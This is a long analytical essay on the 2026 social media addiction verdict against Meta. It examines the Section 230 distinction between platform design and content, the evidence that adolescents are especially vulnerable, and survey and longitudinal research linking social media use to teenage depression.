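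Like counts turn other people's approval into a number, which a teenager can compare with her friends' numbers. Goldfield cited brain-imaging research by Meshi and colleagues in which positive social feedback produced a stronger response than money or appetising food. This is evidence that likes are rewarding, but much weaker evidence that they are harmful, since people can enjoy praise more than money without being harmed by it. The companies questioned Kara Bagot, the plaintiffs' child psychiatrist, about two other studies, by Sherman, that she had cited. She agreed that neither had found that likes caused mental health harm in teenagers. Kuhl replied that Bagot had cited them for a different point, about brain changes and compulsive use. That was a fair defence of Bagot's report, but it does not strengthen the case against likes.

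It is also unclear whether likes count as design or content, since the platform built the counter but another user gives the like. After the trial, Meta argued that Kaley's addiction came from third-party content "such as messages, likes, and photos", in the words of Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026). A free-speech ruling gives Meta some support for treating likes as content. According to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds*, a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that platforms hide like counts from minors by default, because it regarded the rule as a restriction based on content. The ruling did not decide what Section 230 covers.

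Personalised recommendation is the hardest feature to separate from content. The system uses what a user watches to pick more posts likely to hold her attention. Researchers can't vary this feature while keeping the content constant, because the feature chooses the content. They could show one group posts ranked by an algorithm and another group posts in date order, but the groups would then see different posts, or at least the same posts in a different order.

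The evidence on infinite scroll has the same problem. Goldfield describes an endless feed of posts that an algorithm has chosen for the user. If the choice of posts makes the feed hard to leave, part of the apparent effect of scrolling comes from recommendation. The jury's instructions did not allow liability for recommending users' posts to Kaley.

Appearance filters, which smooth skin or reshape a face, may do harm without increasing use. A girl may come to prefer her filtered face, or may compare herself with other people's filtered faces without realising they are altered. Drew Cingel, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, cited a study by Kleemans and colleagues as showing that viewing other people's manipulated pictures causes poorer body image immediately afterwards. This outcome is much closer to the harm Kaley described than a response in a brain scanner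 is, but an immediate effect on body image is still far from body dysmorphia.

The companies objected that this research was about looking at pictures other people had made, which is content, and not about using a filter. Kuhl answered that Cingel had also relied on other work, including a study by Beos and colleagues, which found that some adolescents and young adults who altered their own pictures had poorer body image. That study does concern the use of editing tools, but unlike the research on looking at altered pictures, it doesn't establish cause. It reports an association, and people who dislike their looks have more reason to edit their pictures.

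Kuhl also cited *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision that Section 230 did not block a claim over a Snapchat filter that added the user's speed to a photo or video. The alleged danger was that young people would drive too fast to record a high speed, which didn't depend on anything another user had posted. Beauty filters are a harder case when the complaint is about seeing other people's filtered faces.

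Kaley did not have to prove the harm from each feature separately. Goldfield wrote that the features "collectively" drive excessive use, and Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician who also gave an opinion for the plaintiffs, said that they work in concert. The jury likewise judged the design or operation of each platform as a whole. It could find Meta liable without knowing which features do the damage, although anyone who wants to make Instagram safer would need to know.

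### The missing comparison

At Bagot's deposition, a lawyer for the companies asked whether she knew of any study in which two groups saw the same images, videos and posts but used different platform features. She couldn't name one offhand. She said this was mainly because content is "sort of intertwined with the features".

The companies said her answer alone was reason to exclude her opinions. The answer doesn't prove that no such study exists, because she may have forgotten one under questioning. But her explanation is only partly convincing. Content and features are intertwined on Instagram, which makes it very hard for surveys of its users to separate the effects of the two. In an experiment, though, researchers could build an imitation of the app, load it with a fixed set of posts and make half the participants tap a button to see each new one.

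Kuhl thought the existing research pointed to design even without such a study. Many of the experts' studies had found links between social media use and poor mental health without singling out any type of content. Ramin Mojtabai, another plaintiffs' expert, testified that most of the results held "regardless of content that the participants were viewing". Kuhl concluded that this "tends to suggest" that the harm is content-neutral and therefore caused by features common to all the platforms.

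The inference is weak because a study that links heavier use to more harm, without recording what people watched, can't show that design rather than content is responsible. Mojtabai's phrase would be strong evidence if researchers had compared different types of content and found the same harm with each. It is much weaker if they hadn't recorded what people watched, and Kuhl's own description of studies that "do not focus on a particular type of content" fits that reading better.

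Harm is also hard to attribute to a feature when every user has it. If everyone in a study has infinite scroll, comparing heavy users with light users doesn't compare people with and without it. Heavy users have scrolled more, but they have also seen more posts.

Even an experiment that varied a feature could mislead if researchers didn't look at the content. In a hypothetical experiment with invented scores, researchers randomly assign equal numbers of teenagers to four versions of an app and later measure their depression on a scale where higher scores are worse.

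| Content | Without infinite scroll | With infinite scroll | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmful | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 11 | 13 | 2 |

A researcher who had only the averages would correctly report that infinite scroll adds 2 points across the whole group, but it adds nothing for teenagers with harmless content and 4 points for those with harmful content. She would be wrong to conclude that the effect is content-neutral because she found it without any information about content.

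The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that the law requires only that the design contributed to the harm. It did in the second row, where teenagers who saw harmful posts scored 12 without infinite scroll and 16 with it. The company could have prevented that 4-point increase by changing its product. General causation can also rest on a subset of the population, such as teenagers with harmful feeds. Results like these would therefore support Kaley's side under Kuhl's rule, even though they contradict her inference.

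Damages would be harder to work out. Teenagers with both harmful posts and infinite scroll score 6 points more than those with neither. Removing the scrolling would lower the score by 4 points, and removing the harmful posts would lower it by all 6. Those reductions add up to 10, more than the total harm of 6, because 4 of the points require both causes and are therefore counted twice. No amount of further data could determine how much of those 4 points to attribute to the design. Under Kuhl's rule, a plaintiff could presumably claim for all 4, but not for the 2 points that harmful posts cause by themselves.

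The companies also cited a two-page editorial from 2019 in which Christakis, one of the plaintiffs' experts, wrote that "content drives any observed effects" of media use. He was criticising research that counted only the hours people spent on their devices, and argued that how they spend the time matters more. Kuhl read the sentence as repeating Christakis's view that content does harm, and saw no conflict with his later opinion that features do harm too. She added that an editorial is less rigorous than a peer-reviewed study and that one sentence could not cover everything social media does.

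Her reading fits the editorial's subject better than it fits the word "any". Taken literally, that word means content accounts for whatever effects researchers had found, which leaves little room for design. Christakis was entitled to change his mind, and by the time of the lawsuit he was arguing that people only ever see social media content through features that companies have engineered to increase engagement. The editorial is more of a problem for Kuhl's own inference, because she treated a lack of attention to content as a sign that content was not responsible, while Christakis had complained that studies that measure only time miss what people are watching.

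### An Instagram full of drying paint

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What*, published the day after the verdict, Mike Masnick argued against separating design from content. He asked readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He wrote that nobody would be addicted, harmed or suing, so the features are not harmful in themselves and matter only because of the content they deliver.

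Masnick is right that features need content to work, but Kuhl had already accepted this when she wrote that the platforms could not operate without content. Anna Lembke, the plaintiffs' addiction specialist, also called social media addiction without any content "unlikely". Masnick's example of drying paint doesn't isolate the effect of harmless content, because drying paint is also boring. If every post were a harmless puppy video, a 12-year-old might well watch until two in the morning and be exhausted at school.

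Loss of sleep is the most plausible harm that doesn't depend on what the posts say. Cingel testified that even two minutes of use could be harmful if it interfered with sleep. When Goldfield made a similar argument, the companies replied that nobody would lose sleep looking at a blank screen. That is true, but a post can be interesting enough to keep someone awake without its content being harmful.

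Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reverses Masnick's thought experiment. It describes a feed full of posts about eating disorders, self-harm and drugs, but with no autoplay or push notifications, and a button the user must tap to see each new post. The article argues that this would obviously harm fewer people, because a little friction makes it easier to look away. The prediction is reasonable, but neither it nor Masnick's is an experimental result. Both could be right, as in the invented scores above, where infinite scroll makes no difference to teenagers who see harmless posts and a large difference to those who see harmful ones.

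Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026) that people who say they are addicted to social media are actually addicted to third-party content. Meta made the same argument about Kaley when it asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports.

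Lembke had already answered this in her testimony about the pimple-popping videos. She said that "the medium will overtake the significance of the content", and she attributed this to a feedback loop and the platform's design features. On her account, a person opens the app for its content but is still using it hours later because of its design.

Kaley's history fits Lembke's account, up to a point. She said she used Instagram and not Facebook because she liked the content there. Kuhl accepted that this might be relevant to the cause of Kaley's injuries, but pointed to other evidence that Instagram's features had affected her continued use. The same fact could support Goldman's argument. Lembke testified that the companies' platforms are "more alike than different", so similar features can't explain why Kaley was drawn to Instagram and ignored Facebook. Researchers could test Lembke's claim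 by making the posts duller for people who had used an app for years and for people who had just joined. If the medium does take over, the long-standing users should be slower to leave.

Goldman (2026) has another objection, which doesn't depend on what causes addiction. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, he argues that social media consists of third-party content and that its features are editorial decisions about how to present it. He therefore calls the line between design and publication "illusory". If he is right, Section 230 would protect autoplay even if an experiment proved that it made teenagers depressed, because a publisher keeps its protection even when its choices hurt people.

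Kuhl replied that endless scrolling isn't comparable to an editor's choices in compiling a collection, because it affects how people use the platform whatever the posts are about. This argument works well for autoplay, since YouTube would have the same videos if each one waited for a click. It works badly for recommendation, where changing the design also changes what people see, as Platformer concedes. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, compares the distinction between design and content to the one between how a book is printed and what it contains. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, he says that the line exists in case law but its position is unsettled.

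Other courts have drawn the line between design and content in different places. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's addiction claims against Meta to proceed because the alleged harm came from Instagram's design, not the information it published, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, describes the court as protecting decisions about what to publish but not about how to present it. The judge in the parallel federal litigation gave the companies more protection, holding that Section 230 was a defence for certain design features. State attorneys general challenged that ruling in their *States Answer Brief* (2025).

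In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok because they came too early, as Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reported. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about design, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*.

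## Whether adolescents are more vulnerable than adults

Kaley was a child when she started using YouTube and Instagram, and her jury had to decide whether each platform was likely to be dangerous to a minor. She could have won even if adults faced the same danger, but the plaintiffs' experts also compared the two groups. In an opinion that the Los Angeles Superior Court quoted in its September 2025 ruling, Ramin Mojtabai wrote that young people are more vulnerable than adults to problematic use and addiction. He added that people who already have mental health problems are especially vulnerable to harm from social media.

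People often confuse three claims about who is more sensitive to social media. Teenagers as a group may be more sensitive than adults, 12-year-olds may be more sensitive than 17-year-olds, and some 12-year-olds may be more sensitive than others. Each claim could be true without the others. Peanuts, for example, are much more dangerous to some children than to their classmates, but that doesn't mean they are more dangerous to children than to adults.

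Researchers have to study both teenagers and adults to compare them, ideally with the same amount of use and the same measure of harm, so a study of teenagers alone can't show that they are more vulnerable. Researchers looking for sensitive ages have to follow people through adolescence and show that use has a bigger effect at some ages than at others. Those looking for sensitive individuals have to measure a trait first, then show that the same use does more harm to people who have it.

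### The developmental argument

The usual reason for expecting teenagers to be more vulnerable than adults is that parts of the brain mature at different speeds. In adolescence, the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, becomes more reactive, especially to other teenagers. So do the amygdala and insula, which help people notice what matters emotionally. The prefrontal cortex, which helps control impulses, matures later. For some years, a teenager may therefore care intensely about what her friends think but struggle to resist the urge to find out. Maza, Fox and colleagues (2023) argue in *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media* that likes and messages may strengthen the brain's response to social rewards, making that urge even harder to resist.

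Mitchell Prinstein and Eva Telzer, who co-wrote that paper with others, made the same case to the press. Prinstein said in the NZ Herald that the brain's "inhibition centre" is not yet fully developed in teenagers. Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina who later became an expert for the plaintiffs, gave a broader reason in KSL's *For adolescents, social media might be a brain-changer, researchers say*. She said the brain reorganises itself more in adolescence than at any time except infancy, which makes it more susceptible to its surroundings.

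Studies comparing teenagers' reward systems with those of adults disagree. In the research that Maza and colleagues review, teenagers show more activity than adults when they receive a reward, but in some studies they show less while they wait for one. These findings have led researchers to propose two rival theories: that teenagers chase rewards because their reward system reacts strongly, or that it reacts weakly and they need more to get the same feeling. If strong and weak responses can both count as signs of risk, a brain scan showing either one is weak evidence that teenagers are more vulnerable than adults.

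Sensitivity to other people's approval also differs from vulnerability to harm. A girl who cares a lot about her classmates' reactions may suffer more when they ignore her photo, but she may also enjoy their praise more. Strong responses to likes are not unique to teenagers. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* describes two experiments by Sherman and colleagues in which adolescents and young adults used a simulated feed inside a scanner. In both experiments, giving and receiving likes was associated with activity in reward regions.

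### Habitual checking and the brain

The study by Maza and colleagues, which Gary Goldfield cited in his report on platform design, is one of the first to follow brain responses and social media habits over several years. The researchers recruited pupils from three public middle schools in rural North Carolina and analysed data from 169 of them. Most were 12 or 13 at the start, and they had up to three brain scans, about a year apart.

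In the scanner, each pupil played a game. A symbol showed whether a smiling face, a scowling face or neither was at stake. After about two seconds a target flashed, and the pupil pressed a button as fast as possible. A quick press could earn a smile or avoid a scowl, while a slow press led to a blurred face or the scowl. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone succeeded about half the time, and they measured brain activity while the pupils waited to find out the result.

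At the first session only, pupils reported how many times a day they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Of these pupils, 56 checked more than 15 times a day in total, and the researchers called them habitual checkers. Another 79 checked each platform less than once a day, and the remaining 34 fell in between.

At age 12, the habitual checkers had weaker responses than the infrequent checkers in the amygdala, insula, ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex. Over the following years, the habitual checkers' responses grew stronger and the infrequent checkers' grew weaker. The pattern was similar whether students were hoping for a smile or trying to avoid a scowl. The study therefore concerns anticipation of any reaction from other teenagers, not specifically a craving for approval.

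Because the groups already differed at the first scan, the researchers could not tell whether earlier checking had changed the pupils' brains or brain differences had led some of them to check more. Kaley was using both platforms before she was 12, so a study that starts at that age misses the period that would matter most for someone like her. The researchers also didn't ask about YouTube and measured checking only once, so they couldn't see whether brain responses changed when habits did.

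Something else could have changed both the pupils' social media use and their brains. In Barry's New York Times article, *Social Media Use Is Linked to Brain Changes in Teens, Research Finds*, Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford Social Media Lab and was not involved in the research, said some pupils might, for example, have joined a volleyball team and started spending more time with other people. He said the scans might also have picked up growing extroversion, since extroverts probably check social media more.

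It is also unclear whether the changes are harmful. The Winston Center's *The brains of teens who frequently check social media become increasingly sensitive* describes them as "not necessarily good or bad", because greater sensitivity could help teenagers get along with others online. Telzer co-directs the centre. Maza and colleagues suggest that rising prefrontal activity in habitual checkers means they need more effort to control themselves. That is possible, but the game rewarded quick reactions rather than restraint, so it didn't test their self-control.

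### Telzer's changed assessment

When the study came out in January 2023, Telzer told Barry, "We can't make causal claims that social media is changing the brain." She also said that habitual checkers showed "pretty dramatic changes" in how their brains responded. In her later report for the plaintiffs, she wrote that long-term studies "prove" that heavy use changes the function and structure of the teenage brain in areas associated with addiction, self-control and social belonging.

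The two positions don't have to conflict. Judge Kuhl took the 2023 remark to be about that single study, and a scientist can believe that one study proves little but 20 together prove a lot. But then the other studies have to provide the evidence this one lacked.

The companies also pointed to another interview from 2023, and Telzer explained at her deposition that the literature had since "accumulated exponentially". She said studies with stronger designs, including experiments, now made her confident of "causal links between social media use and depression". If those studies hold up, they are a good reason for changing her mind about depression, but they don't explain her greater confidence about the brain. An experiment in which people feel better after giving up Instagram could show that the app affects mood without scanning anyone's brain.

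Telzer also co-authored a 2025 paper by Burnell and colleagues that called the associations between adolescents' social media use and well-being "inconclusive". Kuhl fairly noted that the paper had five authors and might not fully express Telzer's own view. But the paper came out two years after the interviews, so the growth of the literature can't be the whole explanation.

### Brain responses before addiction-like use

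Telzer's report also cited *Developmental changes in brain function linked with addiction-like social media use* (Flannery, Burnell and colleagues, 2024), which came from the same laboratory, used the same game and seems to have drawn on the same group of pupils. The 103 participants had one to three scans between the ages of about 12 and 15. About 2.3 years after the last scan, when they were 17 on average, they answered questions about addiction-like use and depression.

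The addiction questionnaire was new. Its seven questions, adapted from the DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorders, covered symptoms such as craving social media or letting it interfere with sleep and schoolwork. Answering "sometimes" was enough to count as a symptom. The researchers classed six or more symptoms as severe and put teenagers who reported that many in the high group, which contained 52 of the 103. That share is far above the rates of problematic use in large surveys, so the high group is better understood as the half of an ordinary sample that reported more symptoms.

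Flannery and colleagues studied how pupils' brains responded when a smiling face appeared and how this changed with puberty, which parents rated. In the high group, four regions involved in social thinking responded strongly before puberty and less strongly as it progressed. In the low group, the responses started weak and grew. The researchers suggest that some children start out unusually sensitive to approval, use social media heavily and then become desensitised, much as drug users develop tolerance. Lembke's dopamine account is similar.

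The result depends on how the researchers handled the symptom scores. When they used the full range from zero to seven, none of the areas where they found a link was large enough to pass their correction for chance findings. The links passed only after they split the pupils into two groups by score. Splitting a scale usually discards information, and a finding that appears only afterwards is more likely to be a fluke, though the researchers argue that the split may have reduced measurement error. The paper urges caution about the pattern.

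There is no direct evidence for desensitisation either, because the researchers didn't know how much the pupils had used social media during the years of scanning. Their hypothesis assumed that use had risen over those years. *Longitudinal associations between social media use, mental well-being and structural brain development*, which followed 189 people aged 10 to 25, found that each person's time on social media stayed fairly stable. That would make a single measure of habits at 12, like the one Maza and colleagues used, less of a weakness, but it also makes growing exposure a less likely explanation.

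The two North Carolina studies also point in opposite directions. Habitual checkers started with weak responses that grew stronger, whereas teenagers who later reported addiction-like use started with strong responses that weakened. The studies concern mostly different brain regions and different moments in the game, so these results don't flatly contradict each other. But Flannery and colleagues also checked the moment before the face appeared, the main focus of the earlier study, and found no significant link with addiction-like use. Maza and colleagues treat declining sensitivity as typical development, whereas Flannery and colleagues expected sensitivity to rise. A doctor could not use the two papers to decide from a brain scan whether a 12-year-old was at risk.

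The evidence for depression is more indirect. Weakening brain responses were not directly related to depressive symptoms at 17. In two of the four regions, they were related to addiction-like use, which was related to depressive symptoms in girls but not in boys. That last link is only cross-sectional, because the teenagers reported their addiction-like use and depressive symptoms at the same session.

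In *Screen Time Is Associated with Altered Neural Maturation*, Atalay, Newman and Druzgal (2026) looked for similar changes in scans from the ABCD Study, which follows thousands of American children. More screen time was associated with faster maturation in parts of the cortex linked to reward and slower maturation in parts linked to control. The developmental argument predicts this imbalance, and the sample is far larger than the ones from North Carolina. But the researchers examined screen time in general, not social media, and children with more screen time may differ in many other ways that affect the brain.

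Other findings give the theory less support. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a review of research on adolescents, reports that other studies of screen use and brain development found no effect on how the brain's functions are organised. Those studies did not repeat the North Carolina game with new pupils, so they don't refute its results, but they suggest that any effect is not large or general enough to appear in every study.

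### Comparing teenagers with adults

Very few studies directly compare adolescents and adults. The broadest, *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022), used a British household survey of 72,287 people aged 10 to 80. Participants rated their life satisfaction and estimated their daily time on social media. The link between heavier use and lower satisfaction was strongest in adolescence. Between the ages of 12 and 15, girls who reported very high use were much less satisfied than boys who did. Among people aged 16 to 21, both the lightest and the heaviest users were less satisfied than those in between.

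This is evidence that teenagers differ from adults, but not necessarily that social media harms them more. The comparison across the whole age range was cross-sectional, so unhappy 13-year-olds may turn to social media more than unhappy 40-year-olds do. The two groups also grew up in different decades and may do different things online. The researchers couldn't follow adults in the same detail as teenagers because the survey asked adults about social media only every third year.

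*Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being* followed adults, using four annual surveys of 7,331 New Zealanders. But it compared younger, middle-aged and older adults, and nobody in it was under 15. Researchers could test whether teenagers are more vulnerable by asking randomly chosen 14-year-olds and 40-year-olds to cut their social media use by the same amount, then comparing how much each group's mood improved.

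### Sensitive ages for girls and boys

Orben and colleagues had better evidence for comparing ages within adolescence. They had yearly answers from 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 and compared each person with his or her own usual level. For example, they tested whether a girl who spent more time on social media at 12 than was usual for her was less satisfied with her life than usual at 13. This removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as one girl always having been more anxious than another.

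Extra social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls at ages 11 to 13, for boys at 14 and 15, and for both sexes at 19. Girls usually reach puberty earlier, which might explain why the link first appears earlier for them. Puberty can't explain the link at 19, and the researchers suggest that leaving home may disrupt friendships at about that age. They describe both explanations as speculation because the survey did not measure puberty or changes in people's social lives.

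The effects were small. If a 12-year-old girl moved up one step on the survey's five-step scale of social media use, for example from 1–3 hours a day to 4–6, the model predicts that her life satisfaction a year later would be 0.14 points lower on a seven-point scale. Lower satisfaction also predicted slightly more use a year later, at every age and for both sexes, but this effect was weaker.

The windows are less sharply defined than their exact ages suggest. For girls, the estimated effect was a loss of 0.08 points at 13, inside the window, and 0.07 at 16, outside it. These estimates are almost the same, though only the first was statistically significant. The broader finding that the effect of use varies by age and sex is more secure, because models that allowed this variation fitted the data much better than models that kept the effect constant.

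These numbers represent cause and effect only if the researchers measured everything that changed over time and affected both use and satisfaction. That is a strong assumption for 12-year-olds, who may start at a new school, fall out with friends or see their parents separate. The survey also asked how long people spent "chatting or interacting with friends" on social sites, so a girl who watched YouTube alone for five hours could truthfully have answered "none". Early versions gave Bebo and MySpace as examples of these sites.

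*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a Melbourne study that surveyed 1,195 young people annually, partly supports the idea of an early sensitive period. It estimated that the risks of heavier use were greatest at ages 12 and 13 for all four outcomes: depressive symptoms, anxiety, poor well-being and self-harm. These ages match the British window for girls better than the one for boys.

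The ABCD Study can test the early years of adolescence in a much larger American sample. It recruited children aged 9 and 10 at 21 sites between 2016 and 2018, and *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* uses its first four waves to examine whether changes in use come before changes in mood. But nearly all of them reached 12 or 13 between 2018 and 2022. If social media seemed to affect them more at that age, it would be hard to tell whether age or the pandemic was the reason. The study also has no adults for comparison.

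### Differences between individuals

A sensitive age is an average across a group, and the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Scientists find that the impact of social media on wellbeing varies* (2022), the Cambridge announcement of the British results, says that researchers cannot yet predict which individuals are most at risk.

*Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* found that young adolescents' emotional reactions to people who seemed better off than them predicted increases in depressive symptoms, while the amount they used social media did not. But a girl who reacts badly to such comparisons will also meet prettier and more popular girls at school, so this trait may put her at risk of depression whether or not she has Instagram. To show that it makes her more vulnerable to Instagram in particular, researchers would need to find that the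 same use affects her more than it affects other girls.

In *Neurobiological sensitivity to popular peers moderates daily links between social media use*, Maza, Kwon and colleagues (2023) combined brain scans with daily diaries. They found that the link between teenagers' social media use and their mood depended on how their brains responded to popular classmates. This is better evidence of individual sensitivity, although a day of low mood is very different from a depressive illness.

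### Earlier illness as a vulnerability and a confounder

Mojtabai's claim that existing mental health problems make people more vulnerable is plausible. An anxious girl may check her phone more often, sleep worse as a result and find a cruel comment harder to shrug off. But her anxiety could also be a confounder, causing both her heavy use and her depression as an adult without social media adding anything. The companies would prefer this explanation to the plaintiffs' preferred one, that anxiety made her more vulnerable to social media.

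They may be hard to tell apart just by checking whether heavy use is associated with later depression among teenagers who were already anxious. Suppose researchers did this and found the following results, which are invented for illustration.

| | Light users who later became depressed | Heavy users who later became depressed |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier anxiety | 10% | 10% |
| Earlier anxiety | 25% | 35% |

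Heavy use may harm only anxious teenagers, but the table could look exactly the same if social media had harmed no one. Suppose the researchers recorded whether each teenager had been anxious, but not how badly. Suppose also that 20% of mildly anxious teenagers and 40% of severely anxious ones become depressed, however much they use social media. If three-quarters of the anxious light users are mild cases and three-quarters of the anxious heavy users are severe cases, depression will develop in 25% of the light users and 35% of the heavy users.

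Better measurement of the earlier illness would help, but questionnaires are imprecise and would always miss some of the difference in severity. Many studies don't adjust for earlier illness. Flannery and colleagues describe an analysis that links brain responses to addiction-like use and then to depression in girls. They had recorded depressive symptoms at the start, but the analysis doesn't adjust for them, so some of the girls with many symptoms at 17 may already have been depressed at 12.

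Anxiety can be both a confounder and a vulnerability in the same person. It may lead a teenager to use social media more, and the extra use may then make her worse. Researchers could tell the two apart by randomly assigning some teenagers with anxiety and some without it to cut back. Cutting back should help neither group if anxiety is only a confounder, but it should help the anxious teenagers more if anxiety is a vulnerability.

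## What surveys and long-term studies show about social media and depression

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, made the plaintiffs' broadest claim about teenagers as a whole. In the report that the Los Angeles Superior Court quoted in its September 2025 ruling, she called social media a key contributor to the rise in adolescent depression, loneliness, self-harm and suicide. She drew on trends over time, comparisons of heavy and light users, studies that followed teenagers for years, and experiments.

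Apart from the experiments, this evidence is observational, meaning researchers record what teenagers do without changing it. National trends are the weakest kind of observational evidence because they don't show whether the teenagers who became depressed were the ones using social media.

### The rise in teenage sadness after 2012

Twenge works with data from Monitoring the Future, an annual survey that has covered American 12th graders since 1976 and 8th and 10th graders since 1991. She saw loneliness and depressive symptoms rise suddenly in the early 2010s, just as smartphones were becoming common. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Jason Nagata and colleagues cite a similar rise in the share of adolescents reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness, from about 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021.

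Twenge argued that no other cause fits the timing nearly as well as social media. The 2008 recession, for example, fits poorly because American unemployment fell for most of the 2010s while teenagers reported feeling worse. But researchers can only rule out causes they have thought of, and a lot changed in the United States in those years. Deaths from fentanyl and similar opioids climbed steeply from about 2013, and some of the people who died were parents. A national trend can't separate the effects of causes that rise together, and several moderate causes may fit better than any single one. The timing isn't perfect for social media either. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 began rising after 2007, when few teenagers had smartphones and Instagram did not exist.

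Part of the apparent rise in mental illness may come from changes in how doctors screen for and record it. In 2011 the US health department recommended yearly depression screening for teenage girls, and in 2015 American hospitals switched to a coding system that recorded more fully whether injuries were self-inflicted. Both changes would increase the number of recorded cases even if teenagers' health stayed the same. But they don't explain well the rise in school surveys, which don't depend on doctors. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs every two years, asks students whether they felt so sad or hopeless almost every day for two weeks that they stopped some usual activities. Teenagers may, however, have become more willing to say yes to that question.

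Teenagers in other rich countries got smartphones at about the same time, so if Twenge's explanation is right, their mental health should have worsened too. *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites a worldwide increase in the share of adolescents with depressive symptoms, from 24% in 2001–2010 to 37% in 2011–2020. That supports her explanation, although ten-year averages can't show when the rise began. By contrast, *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) describes a steady increase in adolescents' mental health difficulties over three decades, which would have started long before Instagram.

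In 2023, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski compared the spread of Facebook in 72 countries with surveys of people's well-being and found no sign of widespread psychological harm. However, their younger group included people aged 15 to 34, so the result provides little evidence about 12-year-olds.

The most recent American figures show that teenage sadness can change quickly for reasons other than the arrival of social media. School Nutrition Association's *Data Reveals Key Insights into Teen Mental Health* reports that the share of girls with persistent sadness fell from 57% in 2021 to 53% in 2023. Girls hadn't given up their phones in that time, so the end of the pandemic's disruption is a more likely reason for the fall. That also makes the 2021 peak a bad starting point for measuring the effect of Instagram.

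### Comparing frequent and less frequent users

In 2023, the CDC's survey of high school students asked for the first time how often they used social media. Young, McCain and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers in *Frequent Social Media Use and Experiences with Bullying Victimization*. Of the 20,103 students surveyed, 15,203 answered the new question, and 77% of those said they used social media at least several times a day. Of these frequent users, 42.6% reported persistent sadness or hopelessness, compared with 31.9% of those who used it less often.

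After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and sexual identity, the researchers estimated that frequent users were 35% more likely to report persistent sadness, with a margin of error from 23% to 47%. The 35% is a relative figure; the gap between the two groups in the raw data is about 11 percentage points. The researchers did not adjust for family conflict, household income or earlier depression. The survey's examples of social media were Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and Twitter, so it is unclear how many students were counting YouTube when they answered.

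The results for suicide are less consistent. After adjustment, frequent users were 21% more likely to have considered suicide, but the same share of both groups, 9.5%, had attempted it. Slightly fewer frequent users than other students had made a suicide plan (16.6% against 17.5%), but their risk was 16% higher after adjustment for four controls. Adding another control might change the direction of that result again.

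Dimitri Christakis, the paediatrician who testified for the plaintiffs, quoted these findings in his report and conceded that they could credibly be read as showing that sadness leads to more social media use. He thought it more likely that each increases the other. His example was someone who searches for self-harm videos because she is considering self-harm, and is then shown more of them because of her searches. The example is plausible, but the harm in it comes largely from content, and Section 230 protects the platforms from liability for that content.

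*Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* reports that adolescents with conditions such as anxiety and depression spent more time on social media than those with no condition, by about 0.62 standard deviations. They also compared themselves with other people online more often. Both findings are consistent with reverse causation, in which mental illness changes how adolescents use social media, but they would also appear if social media had made these adolescents ill.

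A two-way relationship between social media use and depression would not clear the platforms. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, points out that if depression drives teenagers to social media and the extra time makes them more depressed, the use is still harmful. Haidt, a social psychologist, has compiled reviews of this research with Twenge since 2019.

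Confounding can also produce a link between social media use and mental health problems. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground* gives an example from about 2,500 children in the American ABCD Study. Those who used more social media had slightly more emotional problems, such as anxiety and low mood, but this association roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The link with behavioural problems, such as aggression, stayed the same size after adjustment.

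The CDC figures also allow a rough check on Twenge's account of the national trend. If frequent social media use caused the whole gap in sadness between frequent and less frequent users, the national rate in 2023 would have been about 32% without frequent use, instead of 40%. Those 8 points are two-thirds of the 12-point rise since 2011, assuming that no student in 2011 was a frequent user. Even on these assumptions, which are very generous to Twenge, something else has to explain the remaining third.

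Her supporters reasonably reply that a girl who stays off Instagram still has friends who spend their evenings on it, so she may be lonelier than she would have been in 2005. If social media harms non-users in this way, comparing them with users will underestimate the harm. A survey of individuals can't test this, because it has no group of teenagers whose friends are all off social media.

### The dispute over small effects

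For several years, researchers mostly argued about whether the association was large enough to matter. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys covering about 350,000 adolescents. Anyone analysing such surveys has to choose which questions represent technology use and well-being, and what to adjust for. A researcher with a theory to defend can try several combinations and publish only the one that supports it. Orben and Przybylski avoided this by running the possible combinations and reporting all the results, a method called specification curve analysis, according to *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, a later trial among students.

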